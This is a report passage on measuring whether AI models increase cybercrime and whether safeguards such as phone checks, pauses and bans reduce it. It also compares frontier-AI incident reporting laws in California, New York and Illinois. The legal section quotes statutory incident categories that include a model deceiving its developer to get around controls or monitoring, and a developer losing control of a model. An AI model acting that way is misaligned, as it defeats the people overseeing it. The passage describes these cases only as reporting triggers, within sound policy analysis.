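Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, asked whether cybercrime rose after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. (A later version of the study is called *Unintentional Consequences*.) They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the counts before an event and checks whether the counts afterwards depart from it. Their model has this form:

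weekly count = starting level + trend × weeks + jump + change in trend × weeks since the event

The last two terms apply only after the event.

Their larger dataset came from AbuseIPDB, a website where server administrators, or their security software, report network addresses that seem to be attacking their servers. The site publishes only the most recent 30 days of reports, so the researchers used Internet Archive copies to collect 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. Their second dataset was 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from the website Chainabuse.

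| Estimate | Malicious addresses reported per week | Cryptocurrency scams reported per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before ChatGPT | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump when ChatGPT came out | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in the weekly trend afterwards | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Reported addresses jumped by about a quarter, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 625,000 to 1,610,000, so the rise is unlikely to be random noise. Luu and Samuel call the later decline trivial beside this one-off jump, but the decline recurs every week and adds up. If their estimate of the decline is right, the extra 1.12 million reported addresses a week had shrunk to about 330,000 by the end of October 2023. The decline was not statistically significant, though, so the extra reports may not have faded at all.

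The bigger difficulty is showing that ChatGPT caused the jump. Luu and Samuel note that a comparison series would help rule out other causes, but they did not include one. The jump remained when they repeated the analysis with a model that accounts for similarity between consecutive weeks. That makes a statistical fluke less likely, but it doesn't rule out another cause that arose at the same time.

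Reporting may have changed. If a large hosting company had connected its security software to AbuseIPDB that December, reports would have jumped without any increase in attacks. A change in how often the Internet Archive saved the site's pages could have had a similar effect. The increase could also be seasonal, since Vu and colleagues note that denial-of-service attacks rise over the Christmas holidays. The AbuseIPDB data include only one Christmas, so the model cannot separate a seasonal rise from the effect of ChatGPT.

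Other events happened around the same time. The first wave of booter seizures began on 14 December 2022. The seizures would have reduced the number of attacks, so they can't explain the rise, but they could have distorted the estimate. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and scammers may have targeted its customers. Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but this accounts for only part of the effect of such an event.

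The speed of the change also casts doubt on AI as the cause. ChatGPT in 2022 could write a phishing message or some code, but it could not run that code or scan a network, so it seems unlikely to have increased the number of attacking addresses by a quarter almost at once. Neither dataset records whether an attacker used AI, and Luu and Samuel advise caution about causes. Their study, which ends too early to cover coding agents, is reasonable evidence that something changed around the end of 2022 but weak evidence that AI was responsible.

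The British study of warning adverts used a similar method but compared Britain with the United States, which had no adverts. A study of an AI safeguard would also need a comparison with a group without it.

### Five questions about a preventive measure

Accurately measuring a fall in crime does not show why it happened or whether it would happen elsewhere. *Introducing EMMIE* (Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, 2015) lists five things that people choosing a preventive measure need to know: its effect, its mechanism, its moderators (the conditions that change the result), its implementation and its economic cost. It notes that evaluations usually address the effect and often ignore the rest. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses the same five headings in its guide to crime reduction.

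A camera in a car park could reduce theft through several mechanisms. It may lead to thieves being caught, make thieves think they will be caught, or remind drivers to lock their cars. If nobody identifies an offender from the footage, the first mechanism cannot explain a fall in theft. The effect of a measure can also depend on moderators, such as the area where it is used. UKRI's *The online tool helping police reduce crime* gives the example of Neighbourhood Watch, which might cut burglary in a wealthy village but do nothing in an inner-city area where few people would call the police.

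The framework also scores the quality of the evidence on each question from 0 to 4, separately from what the evidence shows. A measure can therefore appear highly effective based on poor research. Johnson and colleagues designed the scores for reviews of many studies, but the questions work for a single measure too. The table applies the questions to phone checks, one form of account friction.

| Question | What is known about phone checks on AI accounts | What a provider could record |
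|---|---|---|
| Effect | Unknown; Google's checks raised the price of fake accounts, but nobody measured crime | Misuse by new accounts in countries that get a stricter check and in countries that don't |
| Mechanism | Probably higher costs, possibly fear of being traced | Prices of ready-made accounts, and which countries' numbers offenders choose |
| Moderators | Probably works better on low-profit schemes, and worse where stolen keys are cheap | Results for each type of offence |
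| Implementation | Depends on blocking new sources of virtual numbers | How long each loophole stays open |
| Economic cost | Unknown for honest users | Sign-ups abandoned at the check, and the cost of handling complaints |

What the provider should do next depends on the mechanism. If phone checks work by raising costs, the provider should limit how many accounts each number can verify and keep cheap numbers out. If they work by making offenders afraid of being traced, it would do better to favour numbers from countries that require identification to buy a SIM card. The provider could not choose between these measures using a study that measured only the effect of phone checks.

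### Experiments a provider could run

Software companies often release a change to a small share of users first. If a provider chose those users at random, the release would also be an experiment. Suppose a new safeguard pauses an agent that seems to be spreading through a network without permission. The provider could run the detector on every account from the first day but pause agents only in the first group of accounts, then add another group each week. Since detection would be the same everywhere, any difference between accounts with and without the pause in how often flagged jobs went on to copy large amounts of data would probably be due to the pause.

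The provider would have to keep linked accounts in the same group, or an offender with several accounts could get both treatments. The trial would also need many offenders. Suppose 1,000 offenders are split evenly between the groups, and 60 percent of those who are not paused go on to steal data. The trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about nine percentage points in that share, at the usual significance level. With only 100 offenders, the fall would have to be about 27 points for the same chance of detection, so small providers would have to pool their results. Even a large trial would measure only the crime the safeguard blocks on that provider's model, because a paused offender might finish the job elsewhere.

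The ethical problem is that victims of the unpaused offenders would bear the risk of an experiment they never agreed to join. A provider could defend the delay if it did not yet know whether the pause did more good than harm, for instance because of false alarms, or if it could not have protected everyone at once. It would still have to intervene when the detector revealed a live attack, and stop the trial once the answer was clear. Intervening would reduce the harm recorded in the unprotected group, so the trial would understate the benefit of the safeguard, but letting an attack continue would be worse.

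Testing warnings raises fewer problems because the provider can pause every flagged job and vary only the message. In the honeypot experiments NSCR describes, some intruders saw a threat and others a neutral line such as "the site is loading". A provider could randomly show users either a plain request to confirm the job or a statement that unauthorised access is a crime, then record who stopped, who reworded the request and who came back on a different account. An honest tester might also stop out of irritation, so reviewers who don't know which message each user saw should judge whether a sample of the jobs was legitimate.

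The users in such a trial would still be taking part without real consent, since few people read the terms of service. Vu and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee for their study of booters, and a provider could seek approval from an outside committee. The messages should also be true, so a provider should not tell a user that it has informed the police if it hasn't.

### Evidence from events and records

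A provider can also learn from changes it makes for other reasons. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, blocks far fewer hacking requests than version 5.1 did. Hacking with Fable should have risen after the release on 9 November if the extra blocks had been stopping criminals, and stayed about the same if they had mostly interrupted honest programmers. The new version is also more capable, which might attract offenders, so Anthropic would need to compare the trend with that of a model that did not change. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is less useful because few offenders could have come to rely on the model so soon after its launch.

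This kind of study puts nobody at extra risk, as long as the provider does not weaken a safeguard to test the effect. It does use customers' records for a purpose they may not expect. Publishing weekly totals without any conversations would avoid most of that problem and let outsiders repeat the analysis.

Finding out what blocked users do next is harder. Vu and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to study this because the police redirected the seized booter domains to a page the researchers ran. They logged 2.7 million sessions, discarded the 31 percent that came from bots, and studied how users moved between sites. They had to identify visitors by network address, which can make one person look like several people, or several people look like one.

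An AI provider has better clues, such as payment details and working habits, but it still sees only the returning users it recognises. It could estimate the rest with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one check finds 120 returning offenders, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second check found a third of the first list (40 of 120), so it probably found about a third of all returning offenders, which makes the total about 240. The two checks together identified 160, leaving about 80 unseen. This assumes the checks are independent. An offender who is careless about his payment card is probably careless about his habits too, so the true number would tend to be higher.

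Tracking people this way means keeping profiles of them after a ban, including some people who did nothing wrong. The provider should delete each profile after a fixed period, or as soon as the person wins an appeal.

British police set up fake booter sites that warned the people who registered. Police could do the same with a fake shop for stolen AI access and count how many banned users turned up. Vu and colleagues caution that such operations raise questions about entrapment and accidental harm, so a company should not run one by itself.

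The most direct evidence would come from victims. A provider could give a national cybersecurity agency a list of the organisations its banned users had targeted, with the date of each ban. The agency could then check which organisations later reported a theft or an extortion demand. If bans prevent crime, organisations whose attacker was banned early should report fewer losses than those whose attacker was banned late. However, early bans probably catch clumsier offenders, who might have failed anyway.

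Missing reports also weaken the comparison. Sikra, Renaud and Thomas (2023), in *UK Cybercrime, Victims and Reporting*, found that people and organisations in Britain under-report cybercrime, which makes it hard for the police to judge its extent. The comparison could still be valid if both groups were equally reluctant to report. The agency should do the matching and return only totals, since a list of companies with weak security would be valuable to thieves. The provider would also have to warn the organisations straight away, even though the warnings might change the result.

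### What state laws require companies to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but the incident reports these laws require do not cover ordinary misuse. The California and New York laws do not require developers to report how many accounts they banned, attacks they blocked or victims they found. The Illinois law closely follows the other two, according to lawyers and the legislature's drafts.

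All three require reports of a "critical safety incident". California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm
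- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Criminal misuse would have to come under the second kind, which covers only very large harms. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight. The Illinois General Assembly (2026) used the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds in a May amendment to its bill.

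Probably none of the hacking operations Anthropic has disclosed would qualify. People chose the targets, and no single break-in is known to have cost close to $1 billion. New York also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares, so a breach that reduced the victim's market value by $1 billion would not qualify on that basis alone.

The table compares the reporting rules. The Illinois deadlines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, and the entry on the state's public report comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

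| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What the public receives | Anonymised totals every year from 2027 | Anonymised totals every year from 2028 | A state report with combined information on incidents |

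California and New York exempt the individual reports from their public records laws, so researchers cannot request them. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that an AI model's behaviour triggers the Illinois rules, unlike older data breach laws, which apply when personal data is lost. A company that loses customer records to a thief using a coding agent may therefore have to report the breach while the agent's developer reports nothing.

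The laws come closest to addressing safeguards by requiring safety plans from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California and New York, the plan must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its protections work, but it need only cover catastrophic risks. Illinois will require such plans and audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

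New York may have the most room to ask developers for more data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. In its yearly report, the responsible office can also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and propose changes to the law. It could use the report to recommend that developers publish how many accounts they ban for each type of offence, how long each offender was active before the ban, and how many came back.
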